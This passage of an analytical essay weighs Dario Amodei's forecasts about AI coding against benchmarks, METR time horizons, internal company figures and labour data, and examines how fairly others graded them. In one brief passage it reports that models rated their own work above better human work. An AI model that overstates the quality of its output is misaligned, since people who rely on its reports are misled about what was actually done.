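There are other signs of poor quality. In *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*, rushter, a developer who scans new Python packages for malicious code, complains that many recent ones are "purely vibecoded", meaning that their makers left the coding to AI. He complains that these packages set off false alarms by using risky commands for no reason. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects that had not used AI before, but in all projects they made the code more complex and increased the number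 of warnings from automated checks.

An extreme case from October 2026 shows that lines of code can grow much faster than usable software. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, 12 free applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Word. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines in 12 days, with AI credited on at least 61% of the commits. The makers' own plans rated the typical application as half ready for real work.

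None of these counts covers new features in existing programs, which Patel had also asked about, or software that companies build for their own use. The amount of in-house software could be large. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. US national accounts show no shift from buying software to building it, but they value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so the figures wouldn't change if the same staff built twice as much.

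## How close was AI to doing the whole of a software engineer's job?

In February 2026 AI was not close to doing the whole job, although it could often finish tasks that would take an engineer a working day. By November the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, but they were still poor at deciding what was worth doing. Employment had fallen among the youngest software developers, but by far less than the 90% drop in demand that Amodei expects eventually.

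### Two forecasts, three weeks apart

On 20 January 2026 Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we might be six to 12 months away" from AI "doing most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. He introduced the forecast with "I think, I don't know", according to the forum's transcript. In the interview Patel published on 13 February, Amodei expected AI to do software engineering end to end in "a year or two".

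| Forecast | What AI would do | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, 20 January 2026 | "Most, maybe all" of the job | 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 |
| Patel's interview, 13 February 2026 | The whole job, including technical direction | February 2027 to February 2028 |

Amodei was probably describing different amounts of work in the two forecasts, which he made three weeks apart. Their windows don't overlap, and the second is later by most of a year, but both forecasts would be right if AI could do most of an engineer's job by January 2027 and the rest by early 2028. They conflict only if we hold him to the "maybe all" in Davos, which he hedged with both "might" and "maybe", too heavily for it to count as much of a forecast.

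Some of the coverage dropped the hedge from Amodei's prediction. Haider (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*, quotes him as expecting models to do "all of what software engineers do", leaving out the "most, maybe". The headline also attributes "I don't write any code anymore" to Amodei, who was repeating what some of his engineers had told him. His March 2025 prediction had lost its hedge in much the same way.

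Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was on stage with Amodei and was more cautious. He agreed that coding was easier to automate than natural science because a computer can check the output. But he thought that coming up with the right question was much harder than answering someone else's, and that AI might still lack one or two ingredients for it.

### Is software engineering "AGI-complete"?

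Patel asked whether "end-to-end" included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. "Yes", Amodei said. "I mean all of that." Patel replied that this sounded "AGI-complete", meaning that it would require artificial general intelligence, or roughly human ability at everything.

He argues that setting technical direction takes more than technical judgement. Suppose a bank's engineers must decide whether to replace an old payment system or patch it for another five years. The answer depends on what customers will put up with, which regulations are coming, who is about to retire and how much the bank can spend. An AI that could weigh these well could probably do most other office jobs too. The forecast would then be about far more than programming, and AI writing 90% or even 100% of the code would be weak evidence that it was close to coming true.

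Amodei didn't dispute this, but pointed out that his scale already treated the two separately. Patel acknowledged that the position may be consistent. Amodei's hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that AI would be better than human experts at everything in one to three years. If software engineering needs general intelligence, AI that can do the whole of an engineer's job should arrive at about the same time, and in his forecasts it does.

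His confidence is harder to defend than his dates. He was surer about coding than about AI in general because coding can be verified, but a company has no test for whether it chose the right product to build. Once he included technical direction, he lost much of his reason for being surer about software engineering than about other skilled work. His answer was that models trained on checkable tasks were already getting better at uncheckable ones, but he had himself named how far those skills carry over as his one real uncertainty.

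Patel also argued that AI can't learn on the job. His video editors spend months picking up his tastes and his audience's, and he had found no way to get a model to do the same. Amodei said people who use coding agents rarely complain about this, because a model can read the codebase and learn in one session what might take a new employee six months. Patel thought coding was unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code.

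Both had a point. The code shows what a program does, but often not why somebody built it that way or what they tried first. That may be one reason AI slowed developers down most on familiar tasks in METR's 2025 trial. An engineer may not need this unwritten context to fix a self-contained bug, but it may be most of what they need to set technical direction.

### An earlier forecast that can be graded

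Amodei's November 2024 prediction about coding is much easier to check than his March 2025 one because it specifies a test and a score. The test is SWE-bench, in which a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report and must write a change that fixes the problem and passes the project's own tests. In the podcaster Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that models had gone from about 3% in January 2024 to 50% in October, and that "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%". Two hours later he predicted "at least 90%" in ten months.

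Amodei was extrapolating, and rather cautiously. A straight line through 3% and 50% reaches 97% after another ten months, and so does a symmetrical S-curve, which flattens as scores near 100%. He said progress would have to slow near 100%, and he allowed some room for this.

The forecast failed on both dates. The 50% he cited was Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. In late September 2025, about ten months after the interview, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. Models passed 90% about five months after the later of his two deadlines, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June, Anthropic was describing the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models score too close to 100% to compare them usefully on it.

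This was a decent forecast that came true late. Few people in 2024 expected the score to rise from 50% to above 90% in a year and a half. But measured on the S-curve, progress after October 2024 was only about a third as fast as before, and Amodei had expected it to keep most of its earlier pace.

He also told Fridman that a score of 90% or 95% would mean AI could "autonomously do a significant fraction of software engineering tasks". That claim holds up well. He did not claim that such a score would mean AI could do the whole job, and he expected the parts left to people, such as high-level design, to expand to fill the working day. He predicted that people on Twitter would quote his numbers without the caveats.

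### What a time horizon measures

SWE-bench tasks are mostly small, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI could do longer work. METR's time horizons are meant to measure that. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long people needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

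The number refers to the length of the task, not the time the model spends on it, which may be a few minutes. It also doesn't mean that a model can do every task up to that length. Suppose an engineer's week is made up of eight five-hour tasks, and AI has a time horizon of five hours. The AI would finish about four of them. The engineer would have to find out which four, then do the others or have the AI try them again.

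| Model | Around | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | March 2025 | 1 to 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured when Amodei spoke in Davos. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out shortly before Patel's interview. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks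 later she thought this was much too low.

The early 2026 numbers are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it may have been only slightly longer than its predecessor's or more than ten times as long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A strong model's horizon therefore depends on its results on a few long tasks, and METR had only estimated how long some of those would take a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the chart of these results might soon be obsolete.

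A success rate of 50% is also far below what an employer expects of an engineer. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, and in early 2026 the best was about an hour and ten minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. If we draw a curve of the kind METR uses through those two points, success reaches 95% only on tasks of about five minutes. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when the work has to be reliable enough to go unchecked. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for often sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The 50% figures can't support that prediction without much more argument.

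METR added harder tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

AI models did worse on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. METR had models design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is closer to technical direction than to coding, because the designer has to work out what is worth measuring. On this evidence, AI was still a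 long way from being able to do the technical direction part of an engineer's job, nine months after Amodei said it would take a year or two.

### Tests on real work

Anthropic describes three levels of work that its staff take on as they gain experience. At first they follow specific instructions, such as to fix an export button. Later they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and must work out how to reach it themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems the team should work on.

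Claude could do most of the first kind by early 2026 and was improving fast at the second. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic classed as most open-ended, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these sessions dealt with an upgrade that had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic thought this would normally take two or three days.

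The same figures imply a success rate of 26% in November 2025. If the rate rose steadily, Claude was succeeding at about half of these tasks when Amodei told Patel that "we're already almost there for software engineering".

The 76% figure covers only the tasks that engineers chose to give Claude, and they presumably kept back some that they expected it to fail, so it doesn't show that Claude could do 76% of the hard parts of the job. As engineers came to trust Claude, they may have given it harder tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A bug that nobody noticed until the following week wouldn't appear in the conversation, so the session could still count as a success.

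Anthropic says that "large performance gaps persist" at the third level. Its most relevant test used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A Claude model with access to the session's outcome then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. This is clear progress, but the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test only used moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing what to investigate.

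Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a stricter test using its own staff's work. In February 2026, the month of Patel's interview, one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this in October into a set of regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when judged by the standard Epoch applies to people.

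A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models, including newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. A model can earn most of the marks for work that nobody could publish, such as a well-written report with the wrong main finding. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify what mattered most.

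Most of this isn't software engineering, so it doesn't show how well AI writes or tests code. It is better evidence on the memos, plans and judgement that Amodei included in the job. Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 76%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. He estimates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. On the first ratio, a model that can do 33-hour tasks by METR's method would manage one-hour tasks at OpenAI. The exact ratios don't mean much, because Naam extrapolated his METR figures from other benchmark scores and the companies may have defined success differently. But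 different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and it fits what Epoch found.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most striking case is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so the rewrite was also an advertisement for its own product.

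The supervisor can't have carefully reviewed all the code. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review, one read-through would take more than 1,000 hours, and 11 days is only 264 hours. Supervising a project like this must mean setting up the work, relying on automated tests, and looking closely at the parts that go wrong. By April 2026, Willison thought the bottleneck in programming had moved to testing (*Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, 2026).

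AI wrote practically every line of the project, but a rewrite leaves out much of what Amodei means by end-to-end engineering. The old program already defined what the new one should do, down to the smallest detail, and anyone could run the two side by side to look for differences. People had spent years deciding which features Bun should have and how they should behave, and a person decided to rewrite it in Rust. Rewrites are close to the best case for AI because the job is enormous and almost all of it can be verified.

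### Which steps had AI reached?

Amodei places AI doing 90% of end-to-end engineering tasks at a later stage than AI writing all of the code. Nobody had shown that AI was doing 90% of those tasks in February 2026, even at Anthropic, where Claude was failing about half of the open-ended tasks it was given. "Almost there" was too generous as a description of what AI could do at the time. It is easier to defend as a remark about the speed of progress, given how much Claude improved over the next three months.

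The Davos forecast runs until 20 January 2027. AI may well be doing most of the engineering tasks at Anthropic by then, but according to the company's own figures from August 2026, Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development, which includes a lot besides engineering. It seems very unlikely that AI will be doing all of the engineering tasks by that date. The forecast Amodei gave Patel runs until February 2028, and could come true if AI keeps improving at its present rate. But most of what AI still has to learn is judgement, which has improved more slowly than its coding.

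### Ninety percent less demand for engineers

Amodei gave Patel no date for the last step on his scale, a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. He had been a little more specific with Fridman in November 2024, when he expected people to keep "a huge role" in programming for two, three or four years. That period would end between late 2026 and late 2028, but he didn't say that the jobs would disappear as soon as it did.

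The number of engineers a company needs is roughly the amount of software it wants divided by how much each engineer can produce. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, the top of the likely range for early 2026, and the company wants no more software than before, it needs half as many engineers. If AI makes them 1.1 times as fast, the company needs 9% fewer. For the number needed to fall by 90%, engineers would have to become ten times as fast if the company wanted the same amount of software, or twenty times as fast if it wanted twice as much.

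The clearest sign so far of a fall in employment is among young developers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, studied the records of a large payroll company. It found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers had not fallen. The three economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in all the jobs most exposed to AI, not just programming, was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was putting people out of work on a large scale.

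AI plausibly caused some of this. In the 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers at the same company in the same month, so a company that froze all hiring because of high interest rates wouldn't produce the gap. Beginners also do more of the simple, well-specified work that AI learned first.

But the timing doesn't fit very well. The decline began in late 2022, more than two years before Claude Code came out, and in early 2025 AI was still slowing down some experienced programmers. Technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a company that is cutting back may stop hiring beginners first, regardless of AI. The studies also measure how exposed an occupation is to AI, not whether a given employer used it.

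Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have contributed to the decline.

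AI has probably made it harder to get a first job as a programmer, though nobody knows by how much. None of these studies found anything near a 90% fall in demand. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of software developers and testers would grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034. The bureau based this on how occupations had changed in the past, so its projection would probably miss the kind of sudden change Amodei expects.

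## How have others graded the prediction, and are their methods fair?

Most people who graded the March 2025 prediction called it a miss, and they were right about merged code. Some of them used poor methods, though, and the graders disagreed mostly because they had different kinds of code in mind. The harshest criticism is of how Amodei defended the prediction afterwards.

Three technology news sites graded the prediction early. The Information and Futurism did so in September 2025, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* came out after the six-month deadline. Ryan Greenblatt published his analysis for Redwood Research in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, graded the prediction in February 2026 while going through Amodei's interview with Patel, and John Gruber graded it on Daring Fireball in March.

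| Who | When | Whose code | Which code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | Early September 2025 | Everyone's | All code | "Grade: F" |
| Futurism | September 2025 | Everyone's | Not stated | "Not even close" |
| ITPro | After 10 September 2025 | The software industry's | Code that developers used to write | Not yet true |
| Redwood Research | October 2025 | Anthropic's | Merged code | Probably false; 9–15 months more realistic than 3–6 |
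| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Apparently everyone's | Not stated | "Clearly wrong" |
| Daring Fireball | 13 March 2026 | Everyone's | Every line written that day | Roughly right, but "too facile" |

### How good was the evidence?

The F came from Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which The Information asked how the prediction had held up. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was writing about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is a weak basis for a grade, but the production estimate was good, and close to DX's survey figure for that autumn. The column was also slightly early. It said that more than six months had passed, but it appeared in the week of a 2 September court ruling on Google, when Amodei still had a few days left.

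ITPro waited for the deadline but used old numbers. Its figure for Google dated from late 2024 and its figure for Microsoft from April 2025, so neither could have shown a jump over the summer. It also cited surveys in which developers said they didn't trust AI-generated code, but developers can merge a lot of code they don't trust. Futurism conceded that the share was hard to measure and relied on what it called the consensus. All three sites reached the right answer for the industry, but only because the true figure was so far from 90% that almost any method would have worked.

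Gruber's verdict doesn't match the prediction's dates. He wrote three days after the twelve-month mark, by which Amodei had said AI might be writing "essentially all" code, but he thought AI had probably reached 90%, the figure predicted for six months earlier. If he was right, the first part of the prediction had come true by March 2026, possibly half a year late, but that wouldn't show that the second part had come true.

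Mowshowitz gave no figures. He attributed much of the error to Amodei overestimating how quickly AI coding tools would spread. That only makes sense if the prediction covered everyone's code, because Anthropic's staff had the tools from the start. The explanation fits early 2026 better than September 2025.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

None of these graders claimed that AI was writing close to 90% of the code merged across the industry in September 2025. Gruber came closest to making that claim, but he was talking about a later date and counting code much more broadly.

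Two of the disputes are about facts. Amodei and Greenblatt disagreed about how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing in autumn 2025, which the company could settle from its records. Gruber's guess depends on how much code people generate but never keep, which nobody has records of.

The remaining disagreement comes from how people read the prediction. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel "that happened", and Mowshowitz, responding to the same interview, called the prediction clearly wrong. Amodei meant Anthropic and some of its customers and mentioned no deadline, while Mowshowitz seems to have meant the whole world, so they could have reached opposite verdicts even if they agreed on all the numbers.

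Greenblatt dealt with this by choosing a reading that favoured Amodei and showing that the prediction failed anyway. Some readers doubted that this reading favoured him, because they expected AI to write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work, such as ordinary web applications, than at a company building something new. That was a reasonable guess, but later figures don't support it, since AI's share at Anthropic was at least twice the average in DX's survey.

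This is the fairest method anyone used, because it doesn't require settling what Amodei meant. Gruber thought the prediction had come true on an easy reading, but that wouldn't show that it had come true on harder ones. Greenblatt's reading wasn't quite the easiest available, because he counted only merged code, and he said so.

### What is one miss worth?

Greenblatt, who had predicted that AI would not be writing 90% of the code in time, also tried to measure how much credit Amodei should lose. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down his own probabilities.

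A bit here is a unit of evidence for comparing two forecasters. One forecaster's lead in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability the other gave. A forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability that a rival did leads by one bit, and one who gave it four times the probability leads by two.

Greenblatt takes Amodei to have given the first part of the prediction about a 65% chance, which leaves 35% for failure. He didn't publish a probability of his own, so suppose that a sceptic gave it 25%, leaving 75% for failure. When it fails, the sceptic wins

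log2(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

If it had come true, Amodei would have won log2(0.65 / 0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the sceptic by a little over two to one (68% to 32%), which is a modest change. Even a sceptic who had called the prediction impossible would have gained only 1.5 bits, because on this reading Amodei had left a 35% chance that he was wrong.

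The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's estimate that Amodei was 65% confident, which is sensible and generous to Amodei. Amodei said "I think we'll be there", which some listeners would take to mean 90%. The sceptic would then win by log2(0.75 / 0.10), or 2.9 bits, and should be favoured by more than seven to one.

A yes-or-no score also ignores how late the event was. The sceptic wins 1.1 bits whether AI reached 90% on 11 September 2025 or never will. For Anthropic, Greenblatt's estimate of 9–15 months implies that Amodei was wrong about the time needed by a factor of two or three, and the company's later figures are consistent with that. He was further off for the industry as a whole, because AI's share was still only a little over half in the second quarter of 2026.

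A single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster, but several in the same direction would be stronger. Amodei's 2024 forecast about SWE-bench scores also came true late. Two forecasts are too few to establish a habit, and these two were not independent, since both depended on how fast AI coding improved in 2025. They do make it reasonable to add some months to the next date he predicts.

Public scoreboards don't help much with this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed Amodei's prediction as missed in September 2026, along with three of the other four forecasts it had settled. It publishes a rule for grading each claim, which is more than most critics do. But it aims to record the "loudest" predictions about AI, which tend to be bold. We can learn something about that kind of prediction from its score of one correct in five, but not much about the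 people who made them.

### Was the defence worse than the miss?

Greenblatt saw the episode as some evidence that Amodei makes overly aggressive predictions, but he was more concerned that Amodei wouldn't admit to being wrong. In October 2025 Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this with "on many teams" when Marc Benioff asked about it.

Greenblatt is also concerned about whether people can trust Anthropic on matters other than code. Anthropic warns governments and the public about catastrophic risks from AI, and part of its plan for reducing them is to be a trusted source on what AI can do. It also gains commercially if AI seems to be advancing quickly and Amodei seems to have foreseen it. If Amodei shades the truth on a small question that his own staff could check, people have less reason to believe him on larger ones that outsiders can't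 check.

Greenblatt's large question concerned a forecast that Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. The company expected "powerful AI", better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In a separate analysis for Redwood Research, he put the chance of this at about 6%. He said one failed forecast like that shouldn't change people's minds much, but that it was very important for the forecasters to acknowledge the failure and adjust. He feared that Anthropic would do this late or not at all.

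By February 2026, Amodei's forecast had moved later, whether or not he considers that a correction. He told Patel there was about a 50/50 chance that such AI would arrive in one to three years, a range that starts roughly where his old one ended.

Amodei volunteered the stronger version of the October claim. His defenders can point out that he qualified it as soon as somebody asked, but most people don't hear a whole exchange. His statement to Patel four months later was much closer to the truth, but he still didn't say that the deadline had passed first.

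People also often misquoted Amodei, as in the caption on Fore's article. Mowshowitz, a sympathetic and careful reader, took him to be saying that AI already did "100% of today's SWE tasks", a step Amodei had described as still to come. Greenblatt himself complains that people misread Amodei. These mistakes explain why Amodei sounded tired of the subject, but they don't excuse the October remark.

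Mowshowitz also defends Amodei as less wrong than people who expected little to come of AI coding. That depends on which sceptic he is compared with. Arvind Krishna of IBM had predicted that AI would write 20–30% of code, which matches DX's survey of the industry around both of Amodei's dates. But Krishna's figure was far too low for Anthropic, and by the middle of 2026 it was too low for the industry too.

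Greenblatt was right about the 90% share of code, but he underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. He extended METR's trend and expected models to complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already reached that level by the spring.

Other people's errors don't answer the complaint about candour, because they don't change what Amodei should have said about his own. He could have told Benioff that AI was writing 90% of the code on some teams, that the company as a whole would take longer, and that most of the industry was nowhere near. He would have lost very little by saying this, and it would still have been impressive. Greenblatt was right that the lack of candour was the more serious fault. Amodei spoke loosely and in a way that suited him, but there isn't enough evidence to say he lied.

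### Does it pay to name a bold date?

Mowshowitz thinks the prediction was bad for Amodei's reputation, and takes that as a sign that Amodei meant it. He argues that if everyone else expects something in five years and you expect it in three to six months, you can say two years. You will look brilliant if it happens in six months and be safe if it takes eighteen. In his view, only someone committed to saying what he believes would name the earlier date.

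That assumes Amodei mainly wanted a reputation for accuracy. A chief executive also wants attention, customers and investors, and Anthropic had released Claude Code two weeks before he spoke. Greenblatt points out that Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look faster than it is. The prediction brought the company headlines that a forecast of "two years" might not have, and few readers later check whether a prediction came true.

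The boldness of the prediction therefore can't show whether Amodei was sincere. The short deadline is slightly better evidence, because someone who only wanted publicity could have named a date too distant or vague to check, and he named one within six months.

If Amodei believed in three to six months, giving Mowshowitz's safer date of two years would also have told his listeners less about what the head of a leading AI company expected. Greenblatt worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making checkable predictions, so he promised to go out of his way to praise those who made them. He wants more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, with clear grading rules, about things that matter more than lines of code. His examples are which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers.

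He also showed how this might work in his analysis for Redwood Research. Anthropic had published no checkpoints on the way to powerful AI in early 2027, so he worked backwards from that date and wrote some. To be on course, AI would have to make the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. He expected AI to make them only about twice as fast by early 2027.

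We can roughly check the figure for June. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, started from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. Under a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would now be the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times what it was. Allowing for lower-value code, Kwa settled on about 2.5 times for the second quarter of 2026. That is a little behind the pace Anthropic's forecast needed, but already ahead of what Greenblatt expected by the following year. With only a single deadline in 2027, we could not have made this comparison in the summer of 2026.

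### A version anyone could grade

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, use resolution criteria to define whether an event has happened. Amodei's prediction had none, so he could be wrong and still say that he was right. Bettors can have the opposite problem of foreseeing an event correctly but losing the bet on a technicality in the criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that they now have a rude word for someone this happens to.

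In March 2025 he could have put it like this:

> There is a 65% chance that AI will write at least 90% of the lines Anthropic merges between 11 August and 10 September 2025, and a 30% chance that it will write at least 95% of the lines we merge between 11 February and 10 March 2026. We count a line as merged when it enters a codebase that our staff share or that runs our products. We count it as AI's if a model wrote it and nobody changed it before the merge, and as a person's if we can't tell who wrote it. We leave out lines from ordinary code generators and anything AI produces as training data. We will publish both figures, and how we got them, within a month of each date. If we don't, the forecast should count as wrong.

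The 65% is Greenblatt's reading of "I think we'll be there", and the 30% is a number invented to represent "may". This wording would have prevented most of the arguments about the original prediction. Nobody could have graded it a week early or applied it to the whole industry, and Amodei could not have included scripts afterwards to raise the number. He would also have had to publish a figure in October 2025, when he was telling Benioff that the prediction was true.

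The rule about untraceable lines could still cause a correct forecast to be graded as wrong, for example if Claude wrote 91% of the lines but the company could trace only 87% to it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by picking a few hundred pull requests at random and asking the people who merged them which lines Claude wrote.

Even a perfect count of lines would be a poor measure of how much AI contributes, because AI tends to write longer code. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had done some tasks with AI and some without. With AI, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished task, with a middle estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. If AI uses 1.83 lines where a person would use one, then 90 lines from AI do the work of about 49 from a person, and AI that writes 90% of the lines contributes only 83% of what the code does. Some of that code also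 has little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

A forecast about the whole profession would need different terms, because no company can count everyone's code. Amodei could have named a group of large software companies and asked an outside firm to survey their developers, or predicted what Google would report. Nobody would expect a speaker to recite all the terms on stage, but he could have said "at Anthropic, counting the code we merge" in about three seconds, and the company could have posted the rest the next day.
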